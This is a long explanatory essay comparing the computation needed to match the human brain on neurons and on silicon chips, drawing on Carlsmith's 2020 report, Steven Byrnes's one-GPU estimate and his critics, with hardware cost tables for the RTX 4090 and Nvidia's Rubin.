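# Can Silicon Chips Do What the Brain Does at a Feasible Scale? Comparing Algorithms and Substrates

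## The question, and the basic facts about brains and chips

Since the 1950s, researchers have argued about how much computing hardware it would take to match a human brain. The brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on some 20 watts, about as much power as a dim light bulb. Estimates of the silicon needed to do the same work range from a single gaming graphics card to more chips than the world could make, a difference of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

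The answer matters most for forecasts of artificial intelligence. Human-level AI will not arrive soon if it needs an impractical number of chips, however good the programmers are, but hardware is no obstacle if one chip is enough. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) investigated the question for Open Philanthropy because the grant-maker wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do the tasks that people do.

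In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) also linked the question to regulation. Governments could plausibly monitor an algorithm that runs only on thousands of data-centre chips, but could hardly monitor one that runs on a gaming PC. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one high-end PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, a few years after people learn how to build it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer from 108 people had been equivalent to about 3,600 such cards, even though the question used a less demanding standard of human parity.

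Cheap hardware would remove one obstacle to matching the brain, but we would still need the right program. We also can't infer the resources needed to create a program from those needed to run it. In machine learning, training a system takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by ten zeros) to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to learn how. The debate about matching the brain is mostly about the resources needed to run a program.

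### Three senses of "brain-equivalent"

A machine could match a brain by copying its physical activity, running its algorithm, or performing its tasks equally well. These three approaches can require enormously different amounts of hardware.

Copying the brain's activity is called emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a model that matches only the outputs, and so does not qualify, is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

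Running the algorithm means reproducing the steps the brain uses to learn, model the world and make plans, while leaving out cell activity that isn't part of those steps. Doing the tasks is the loosest sense, because any method counts. Carlsmith asks about this last sense, and he warns that the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

Suppose that thought consists in carrying out an algorithm, which some people deny. Then a good enough emulation of the brain runs that algorithm, and a machine that runs the algorithm can do the tasks. So doing the tasks requires at most the resources needed to run the algorithm, and running the algorithm requires at most the resources needed for a good enough emulation. A very high estimate for emulation is therefore an upper limit on the other two requirements, and gives no reason to think that they are close to it.

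### Algorithm and implementation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and which steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Different algorithms can solve the same problem, and different physical systems can run the same algorithm.

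Old video games show how much the computing power needed to imitate a machine depends on the level of detail copied. Byrnes retells the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console whose processor ticked about 3 million times a second. Programmers write software that imitates the console so that its games can run on a PC. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 million ticks a second, roughly eight times the console's rate, played the games well, though the software often needed patches for particular games and the picture did not always match pixel for pixel. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to get it to full speed on a PC a thousand times faster than the console. Another program simulates every transistor in even older machines, and as of 2011 the fastest PC on sale could not run *Pong*, a tennis game from 1972, that way in real time.

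The comparison is too favorable to optimists in two respects. The programmers had the complete code of every game, but nobody has the brain's code. A console and a PC also offer much the same basic instructions, while neurons and chips are very different substrates. A substrate is the physical material that carries out an algorithm. Each substrate performs a few operations directly and efficiently, called its low-level primitives, and a mapping is a way of building the algorithm's steps out of them. A step with no well-suited primitive is a bottleneck, because its mapping is long and wasteful. Neurons can have bottlenecks as well as chips, so a fair comparison measures the resources the algorithm needs on each substrate.

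### Neurons and transistors

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals down another fibre called an axon. When the incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and changes in their strength are a large part of how brains learn.

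In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such units could perform simple calculations with true and false statements (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). Artificial neural networks descend from that idea, but many biologists think it leaves out too much. *Cellular computation and cognition* (Fitch, 2023) describes the single neuron as a complex computing system that stores information in the shape of its dendrites and in chemical marks on its genes, as well as in its synapses. How many arithmetic operations a neuron is equivalent to depends on who is right, so the arithmetic rows of the table below have no agreed figure for the brain.

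Even the number of synapses is uncertain. Carlsmith gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Byrnes argues for the lower figure because the higher one assumes that every neuron has the thousands of synapses typical of large cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Neuron counts support him. In 2009, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs.

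A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that add and multiply. A clock synchronizes the circuits, and its rate is the number of ticks per second. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but neural networks use the same arithmetic.

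The usual measure of a GPU's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with decimal points. For the RTX 4090 one can derive the figure from Nvidia's specification. The card has 16,384 arithmetic units, each can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, and the clock ticks 2.52 billion times a second:

16,384 × 2 × 2.52 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

That is the peak rate for 32-bit numbers. Specialised circuits on the same card run several times faster on numbers with fewer bits.

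A GPU stores the numbers it computes with in memory chips beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from those chips each second. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read all of it about 42 times a second. Whether that is fast enough for thought is a separate dispute from whether the GPU can do enough arithmetic.

The table compares the brain with this card and with Nvidia's Rubin, the leading data-centre accelerator (a chip for large AI workloads) of 2026. Rubin's first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), and Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run it in their clouds. Most of the chip figures come from Nvidia. Rubin's clock rate, power and transistor count come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Its price is a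 Morgan Stanley estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*, and the older card's prices come from TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090*.

| | Human brain | RTX 4090 (2022) | Rubin GPU (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | about 86 billion neurons | 76 billion transistors | 336 billion transistors |
| Synapses | about 10¹⁴ | none | none |
| Rate | 0.1 to 1 spike per second, on average | 2.52 billion ticks per second | 2.38 billion ticks per second |
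| Signal speed | about 1 to 100 metres per second | tens of millions of metres per second or more | the same |
| FLOP/s, 32-bit numbers | disputed | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP/s, 16-bit numbers | disputed | 1.7 to 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP/s, 8-bit numbers | disputed | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory | disputed | 24 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | disputed | 1 terabyte per second | 19.2 terabytes per second |
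| Power | about 20 watts | 450 watts | 1,800 to 2,300 watts |
| Price | | $1,599 at launch, $3,398 in July 2026 | about $55,000 |

The card has nearly as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but this is a coincidence and doesn't help answer the question, because a transistor does far less each time it switches than a neuron does each time it fires, and it switches far more often.

In the FLOP/s rows, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as the gaming card with 32-bit numbers but 26 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, because Nvidia devoted the newer chip's resources to low-precision arithmetic. Rubin's advertised rate with 4-bit numbers is higher still, at 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but Chu and colleagues explain that it depends on skipping zeros in the data. The rate is 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for data without many zeros, and many engineers doubt that the skipping will work well.

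### What counts as a feasible scale

Three tests can settle whether a brain-equivalent machine is feasible in practice. The number of chips it needs should be small compared with the number factories already make. Its electricity should cost less per hour than a person's wage. Its total hourly cost, including the price of the chips spread over their working life, should also be less than the wage of a person who does the same work. All three tests assume the machine thinks at human speed, since a slower one could need fewer chips and less electricity.

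Electricity is the easiest test to pass. Suppose a machine draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $3 an hour, compared with a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The brain's low power use matters a good deal for a battery-powered robot, but much less for a machine plugged into the grid.

Buying chips costs more than powering them. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs sells for around $7.8 million, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, or about $108,000 per GPU including processors, networking and storage. Nvidia plans for 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each. If the hardware runs continuously for four years, one Rubin costs about $3.50 an hour, including electricity. An RTX 4090 at its 2026 price costs about 16 cents an hour, excluding the rest of the PC. For $60 an hour, an ordinary wage for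 an American software engineer, an employer could run about 17 Rubins or some 360 RTX 4090s. A mind that needed the whole 100-megawatt site would cost nearly $140,000 an hour, which would make it too expensive to employ even if it were a major scientific achievement.

These calculations are rough and leave out buildings, staff and profit. Prices rise as well as fall. The RTX 4090 has doubled in price since its launch, and Observer reports that customers renewing rentals of older Nvidia processors have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

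Numerical precision can matter more than the price of chips. The median Metaculus forecast was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Running the brain's algorithm at that speed would take about 2,300 Rubins and cost $8,000 an hour if it needs 32-bit numbers, but 17 Rubins and about $60 an hour, the engineer's wage, if 8-bit numbers are enough. Low precision may well be enough because neurons are noisy, but the forecast doesn't specify the precision, and feasibility depends on it.

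### Early estimates

Von Neumann, after whom the bottleneck between a computer's memory and its processor is named, began the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958. He compared the speed, size and energy use of neurons with those of vacuum tubes and transistors, and concluded that brains favour many slow parts working at once, while computers favour fewer, faster parts working in sequence. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the work of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. He arrived at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed 10¹⁶ calculations per second for matching the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ for copying it neuron by neuron. Both men knew that software would be needed too, though Carlsmith notes that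 Moravec thought computing power determined the pace of progress. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered only emulation in their 2008 roadmap, and their estimates rose with the level of detail: about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons, and 10²² for one that follows the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches. Carlsmith considered only the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, and thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough. Much of the spread between these figures exists because they are estimates of different things.

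## The view that thought fits neither neurons nor transistors well

Most estimates of the hardware needed to match a brain start from its cells. The estimator counts the synapses, decides how many arithmetic operations it takes to imitate each one, and multiplies. Byrnes thinks this is the wrong calculation. In an online exchange with a sceptic who works in computational physics, he gave a short argument for a different one:

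1. People have invented quantum mechanics and travelled to the Moon. An algorithm that can do such things has to build generative models, which are internal models that can produce predictions or examples of what they represent. It also has to edit those models, query them, search through them and compose them into new ones.
2. Neurons offer operations of a very different kind. They fire spikes, and their dendrites produce local pulses of their own, called dendritic spikes. Proteins inside the cell set off chains of reactions, and cells release and detect neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules.
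3. Chips offer transistors that switch, currents that run along wires and capacitors that charge up.
4. Nothing in the chip's list is a good match for building or searching a model, so a program that thinks will have inefficient bottlenecks. But nothing in the neuron's list is a good match either, and the brain gets by with inefficient workarounds of its own.

We should therefore compare the resources needed to run the algorithm on chips with those needed to run it on neurons. The usual estimates instead give the resources needed to imitate neurons with transistors. A program that does this is doubly inefficient because it reproduces the roundabout way neurons carry out each step of thought and also needs many operations to reproduce each spike.

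Neurons are much slower than chips. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so in the 0.3 seconds that Byrnes allots to a single thought, a signal can pass through at most about 300 neurons in a row. An RTX 4090 goes through about 750 million clock cycles in the same time. Byrnes argues that neurons are too slow for any operation that needs more than a few sequential steps, so the brain must use some other method, usually one that occupies many cells at once. He suspects that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals.

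Another example is how the brain labels things. On one theory, it represents an item by a random group of active neurons from a large pool. Byrnes points out that a programmer could give each item a serial number instead, and 20 bits are enough to number a million items. This may lose something, because overlapping groups of neurons can record which items are alike and serial numbers can't. But a programmer, unlike the brain, can choose whichever method suits the task. A similar example is the minicolumn, a closely connected unit of about 100 neurons in the cortex. Nobody knows quite what minicolumns do, but Byrnes guesses that a future programmer would write one function to do the same job and would have no reason to build it from 100 simulated neurons.

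### The calculator and the games console

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* illustrates the argument with two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the chip inside a pocket calculator and use the simulated chip to multiply them. The simulation has to track thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors as they affect one another over time.

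Suppose, for illustration, that the calculator chip has 5,000 transistors, the simulation performs ten operations for each one at every time step, and the calculator needs 1,000 time steps to multiply. The laptop then uses 50 million operations to do a multiplication it could have done directly with one. Someone who knew multiplication only from taking calculators apart might conclude that it requires 50 million operations.

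In the Super Nintendo example, the faithful copy needed about 120 times as many clock ticks per second as the rough one, based on the clock rates Byrnes gives. The true difference is probably larger, because later processors also do more work in each tick.

mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), an article from the developers of another console emulator, describes the same trade-off. For years most players used ZSNES, a wildly inaccurate program that ran the popular games well enough for few people to want anything better. The accurate alternative, higan, reproduces the console's behavior tick by tick. It is infamously slow, partly because it has to keep switching between the different pieces of simulated hardware.

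Two details in mGBA's account complicate the analogy. ZSNES failed completely on some games, so a rough copy of the brain's algorithm might also do most things well but lose some particular ability altogether. Any inaccuracy was also a problem for speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, so the accuracy needed depends on the purpose. A person who hopes to preserve their own mind in a computer may need as much accuracy as a speedrunner, while an employer who wants the work done is closer to an ordinary player.

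### From the argument to one graphics card

The argument so far gives no number. To get one, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of synaptic events, where a synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. With the lower of Carlsmith's figures for the number of synapses, the brain handles

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second.

Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each event, and Byrnes is comfortable with 1. Byrnes's main evidence is a theory that a group of synapses on a dendrite in the cortex computes little more than a few ANDs and ORs. Logic that simple should take much less than one FLOP per event. Byrnes calls this only suggestive, because he strongly suspects that synapses and dendrites do other things as well.

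At one FLOP per event, 10¹⁴ events per second require 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes then divides the requirement by a further factor of about 100, to account for the difference between simulating neurons and writing the algorithm sensibly for a chip. The calculator is meant to support this step, but he says he offers no justification for the size of the factor. The reduction would bring the requirement down to 10¹² FLOP/s, about 1% of what the card can do. His conclusion doesn't depend on it. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, and the factor of 100 is a safety margin in case another assumption is wrong.

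He sees smaller savings too. The brain handles smell and other things that a scientist's work doesn't require, and he guesses that leaving them out would save a factor of two. The brain's design is also unlikely to be the best one for science, because people have evolved very little since science began.

Byrnes takes a position between two views. Some expect programmers to beat the brain's efficiency easily, since there was little evolutionary pressure for people to be good at writing code or inventing technology. Byrnes has only limited sympathy for this view, because when he reads a new proposal for how intelligence could work, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or has a better design. Others expect programs to remain far less efficient than brains for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. Byrnes mostly rejects this view because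 he thinks a small team could work out the necessary tuning by trial and error.

His 75% probability for one RTX 4090 applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, assuming the new AIs don't do much to improve it. He also gave 85% to a weaker claim, that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be able to run a human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or more. By his figures, the Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is too high by a factor of at least 3,000. One explanation he considered for the gap is that a very large language model might pass the forecasters' easier test by brute force.

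Byrnes thinks that being wrong by a factor of ten would matter little. In 2023 a customer could rent eight connected A100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of the time, for less than $10 an hour. He argues that AIs as capable as John von Neumann would still transform the world at $10 an hour each.

Byrnes is less sure about the hardware needed to train such a system. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so training the brain takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that training an AI would take several hundred million times the computation of one year's work, a figure Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the discrepancy. If the brain's ratio applied to AI, people could train a human-level AI on ordinary hardware as well as run it.

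### Corrections and doubts

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, both about memory. He had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, but raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after readers reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. He had also confused the amount of useful information in a brain with its capacity to hold information, which may need to be much larger for the brain to learn well. He kept both probabilities because he thought his estimate had room for errors of this size. The first correction matters more for a single card than he allows, because 100 gigabytes don't fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

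*Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025, returns to the scenario of a "brain in a box in a basement", where a small team builds a superintelligence with very little computing hardware. In December 2025 he added the Super Nintendo example to the older estimate and again left the probabilities unchanged.

Byrnes also listed the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that AI researchers will miss some important principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation. They would make up for it with more hardware, and nobody would find the principle for years. This is a serious gap in the argument, since the comparison of substrates assumes the same algorithm on both. If programmers only have a worse algorithm, the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much they will need.

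Byrnes next lists unknown unknowns, then the possibility that his reasoning about memory is confused and a machine needs 10 to 100 terabytes. He gives a low weight to his next worry, that researchers will settle on a bloated algorithm in which only one small part is needed. This happened with attention, the technique language models use to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. Researchers first used it with many other components that later turned out to be unnecessary. Byrnes expects that someone would spot a similar mistake within three years. His last worry is an objection from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware and thinks that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's comments.

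### Yudkowsky's much smaller machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has made far bolder claims about hardware. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with poorer control of fine movements. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually get one to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to come close.

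Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim, and he doubts the one about the 286. The processor can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed in a world as complicated as ours. It is also too slow to make up for this by working things out again each time. He doesn't pursue the question, because the practical consequences are the same whether an RTX 4090 is just enough or far more than enough.

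Another critic of the 286 claim tested it on a simple task, catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. Suppose the computer has to find the ball in three small grey images of 320 by 240 pixels. A standard image filter needs nine multiplications and nine additions for each pixel, which take a 286 about 180 clock cycles. At 12.5 million cycles per second, the filter takes 1.1 seconds per image, so the ball has landed before the computer finishes all three images at 3.3 seconds.

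An engineer who had written vision software replied that nobody with a slow computer would do it that way. The program can first look at one pixel in 16 to find the interesting region, then ignore the rest of the picture. He had once used tricks like this to take a program from 8 images per second using the whole processor to 30 images per second using 5% of it, which cut the computation per image by a factor of 75. The critic had calculated how much computation one method needs and assumed that the task itself needs that much, which is the mistake Byrnes finds in estimates based on simulated neurons. Still, a ball is much easier to deal with than quantum mechanics, and no such trick gets around the limit on memory.

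Yudkowsky doesn't think we can use claims about hardware to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines a conversation with Moravec, who puts the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and therefore expects strong AI around 2010. The imagined Moravec is confident that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. Computers got faster roughly as Moravec had predicted, but nobody had a program for strong AI. This criticism doesn't apply to Byrnes's estimate, which holds only once people know how to write the program.

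### How large the mismatch is on each side

The logic of the four steps is sound, but its conclusion is limited. We can't infer that thought requires as much computation as simulating a brain, just as we can't infer that multiplication requires as much computation as simulating a calculator. But if both substrates are badly suited to thought, chips could still be the worse of the two, and the argument doesn't establish whether they are.

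A little algebra makes the gap clear. Suppose that a brain spends *b* synaptic events on an average step of its algorithm, and that a well-written program spends *c* FLOP on the same step. If the brain handles *S* synaptic events per second, then a machine that thinks at human speed needs

*S* × *c* / *b* FLOP/s.

One RTX 4090 has enough arithmetic if *c*/*b* is below about 8 for *S* = 10¹³, or about 0.8 for *S* = 10¹⁴. Good simulations of neurons give an upper bound on this ratio, since a program never needs more arithmetic than it takes to imitate each event, but Byrnes shows that they don't give a lower bound. His calculation puts the ratio at 1, or at 0.01 with the extra reduction. We can't measure the ratio because nobody knows the algorithm.

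Some of his readers think the ratio is much higher. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, argued for 1,000 FLOP per second for every synapse, or 10¹⁷ in total. A computer engineer who works on AI chips reached almost the same figure by assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all updated 1,000 times a second. Byrnes answered that this assumes a simulated neuron for every real one, which he thinks a good program would avoid. The engineer also expected people to find something better than the brain's circuits, and compared this to building aircraft without flapping wings.

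A third reader's argument for 10¹⁷ is harder to dismiss. GPUs reach full speed only on dense grids of numbers, but the brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that most of the possible connections between neurons don't exist. Representing 10¹⁴ synapses as a dense grid takes at least 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero, and a GPU would have to work through all of them perhaps 100 times a second. The reader thinks sparse circuits save computation in general. If so, any good algorithm for thought might be sparse, and GPUs would handle it badly for the same reason. If sparse wiring is just a quirk of biology, a programmer can do without it.

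The table gives the arithmetic under each assumption, with the card's peak rate for 32-bit numbers and its 2026 price. It leaves out memory.

| Assumption | FLOP/s | RTX 4090s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per synaptic event, reduced by a factor of 100 | 10¹² | 1% of one card | less than 1 cent |
| 1 FLOP per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 | about 20 cents |
| 100 FLOP per synaptic event | 10¹⁶ | 120 | about $19 |
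| 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 | about $190 |

The last row would refute the claim about one card. But with 8-bit numbers, it would require only about 150 cards and $24 an hour, well below an engineer's wage. So the claim that the arithmetic is affordable is much safer than the claim about the gaming PC, which is the one Byrnes's critics mostly attack.

There is also evidence that neurons are very badly suited to some tasks. A person might need ten seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers, during which the brain handles up to 10¹⁵ synaptic events, while a chip needs one operation. Chess is a less extreme case. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked in 2018 that it takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain" to play much better than any human. As a rough check, Byrnes guesses that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million adjustable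 numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it isn't clear how much better. If it is only slightly better, a machine built for science could need far less computation than a brain.

The computational physicist in the original exchange drew a more pessimistic lesson from this kind of variation. Byrnes had pointed out that one consumer graphics card can run a language model or an image generator. He said these programs were less capable than people but were plainly doing something, and he found it implausible that the brain's work is more than 1,000 times harder to compute. The physicist thought it fairly likely that it is, because the computing power that different tasks require in his field often varies by many orders of magnitude. He also argued that language models had sifted the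 data of the whole internet, which no person can do, and still performed worse than people at many tasks. He said he would be surprised but "not totally shocked" if the Earth's resources turned out to be too small for human-level AI on silicon.

In the same exchange Byrnes granted that a machine might conceivably need 10¹⁰⁰ chips, and cited his rebuttal of one very high estimate. He also admitted that his intuition about graphics cards is hard to formalize. The physicist's evidence from language models has weakened as the models have improved, but he is still right that two impressive tasks need not take similar amounts of computation. That doesn't yet make thought on silicon infeasible. A thousand RTX 4090s cost $160 an hour to run, less than three times an engineer's wage. A million cost $160,000 an hour, and Byrnes's four steps don't rule out needing that many.

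## The view that counting the brain's operations gives a sufficient budget

To show that doing what the brain does wouldn't take a million graphics cards, we need an upper limit on the computing power required, and the brain may supply one. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the only similar bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, and you can know this without finding a cleverer design that might need far fewer.

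Carlsmith uses this analogy to explain the aim of his 2020 report, the standard work on the subject. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task people can do, not the smallest such number. He also avoids calling his number the brain's "equivalent". If the old bridge is steel, it has no obvious equivalent in bricks, but we can still ask how many bricks would do the same job.

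Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, so he consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's working parts.

### The mechanistic method

Far more happens inside the brain's cells than any computer could simulate, so Carlsmith looks only at the signals that cells send one another. A process inside a cell can affect how well the brain does a task only if it changes those signals. A model that responds to incoming signals as the cell would can therefore do the cell's job, even if it leaves out most of the chemistry.

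The main signals are spikes arriving at synapses, and the basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The number of synapses is based on roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is much lower than the figure of about 100 spikes per second often assumed in older estimates. Carlsmith relies mainly on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie of how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, or 0.94 if he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they probably miss many neurons that rarely fire.

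The lower figure of one FLOP per event comes from a simple model of the synapse. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a program can represent this with one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough, because most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are below 5 bits. The upper figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

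A model also has to determine when each neuron fires. This might seem cheap, since synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. But a simulation may have to check a neuron a thousand times a second even if the neuron fires only once. The cost then depends on the model:

| Model of the neuron | How often it updates | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
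| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows electric currents through the cell membrane | every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more detailed than necessary and based his upper estimate on it. He knew of one experiment that suggested a total of about 10²¹, but didn't consider it strong evidence by itself.

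Dendrites could increase the computation needed to model a neuron, because each branch may process its inputs before passing them on. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that their tree shape limits the increase. If each addition takes one FLOP and the final decision to fire takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and make a small decision of their own, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of 11 at most. But this limit depends on the model already processing every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts synapse operations only when spikes arrive, and he admits that updating 100 branches per neuron every millisecond could multiply his synapse budget by 100.

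### Learning, glia and other chemical signals

The multiplication has no separate term for learning. Carlsmith argues that his allowance of up to 100 FLOP per event probably covers it, partly because many of the changes involved in learning are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Proposed learning rules also require fairly little computation. A rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Still, he counts learning among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain might also tune its ion channels, the tiny gates in the cell membrane, which greatly outnumber synapses.

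Carlsmith adds nothing to the budget for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, although some of them respond to synapses and influence neurons. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, though scientists long believed it had ten times as many. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would at most double the budget. Glia probably take less computation, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

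He treats neuropeptides the same way. These molecules drift slowly between cells and act on whole groups of them, and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet. They clearly affect behavior, but that doesn't mean modeling them takes much arithmetic.

These arguments are plausible but not conclusive. Carlsmith mostly defers to computational neuroscientists, who generally treat such signals as secondary, though he accepts that this view may come from old assumptions and limited instruments.

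### Where the count could be wrong

The budget depends most on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Finer time steps would raise the figure further. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second, though such precision may be rare.

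The count could also be far too high. Nvidia's V100 GPU has about 20 billion transistors and a billion clock ticks per second. If we didn't understand the chip and budgeted one FLOP per transistor per tick, we would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, when it actually performs about 10¹⁴. The estimate would be 200,000 times too high, for the same reason as in Byrnes's calculator example. Counting the operations of neurons may lead to a similar overestimate. Activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, so a program might be able to model the network without modelling each neuron.

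Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower estimates more convincing than those for higher ones. Experts disagree partly because some accept a simple model of the neuron until someone shows that it fails, while others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows otherwise.

The bridge analogy makes the budget seem safer than it is, because people have crossed the old bridge but nobody has yet run a mind on simple model neurons. When Carlsmith wrote, researchers couldn't even reproduce the full behavior of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, though they had mapped its wiring by 1986. This failure shows how little anyone has tested the claim that simple model neurons are good enough. It isn't evidence for a bigger budget, because computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

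### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method, as Carlsmith calls it, largely avoids questions about cells. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer uses, and scales the result up to the whole brain.

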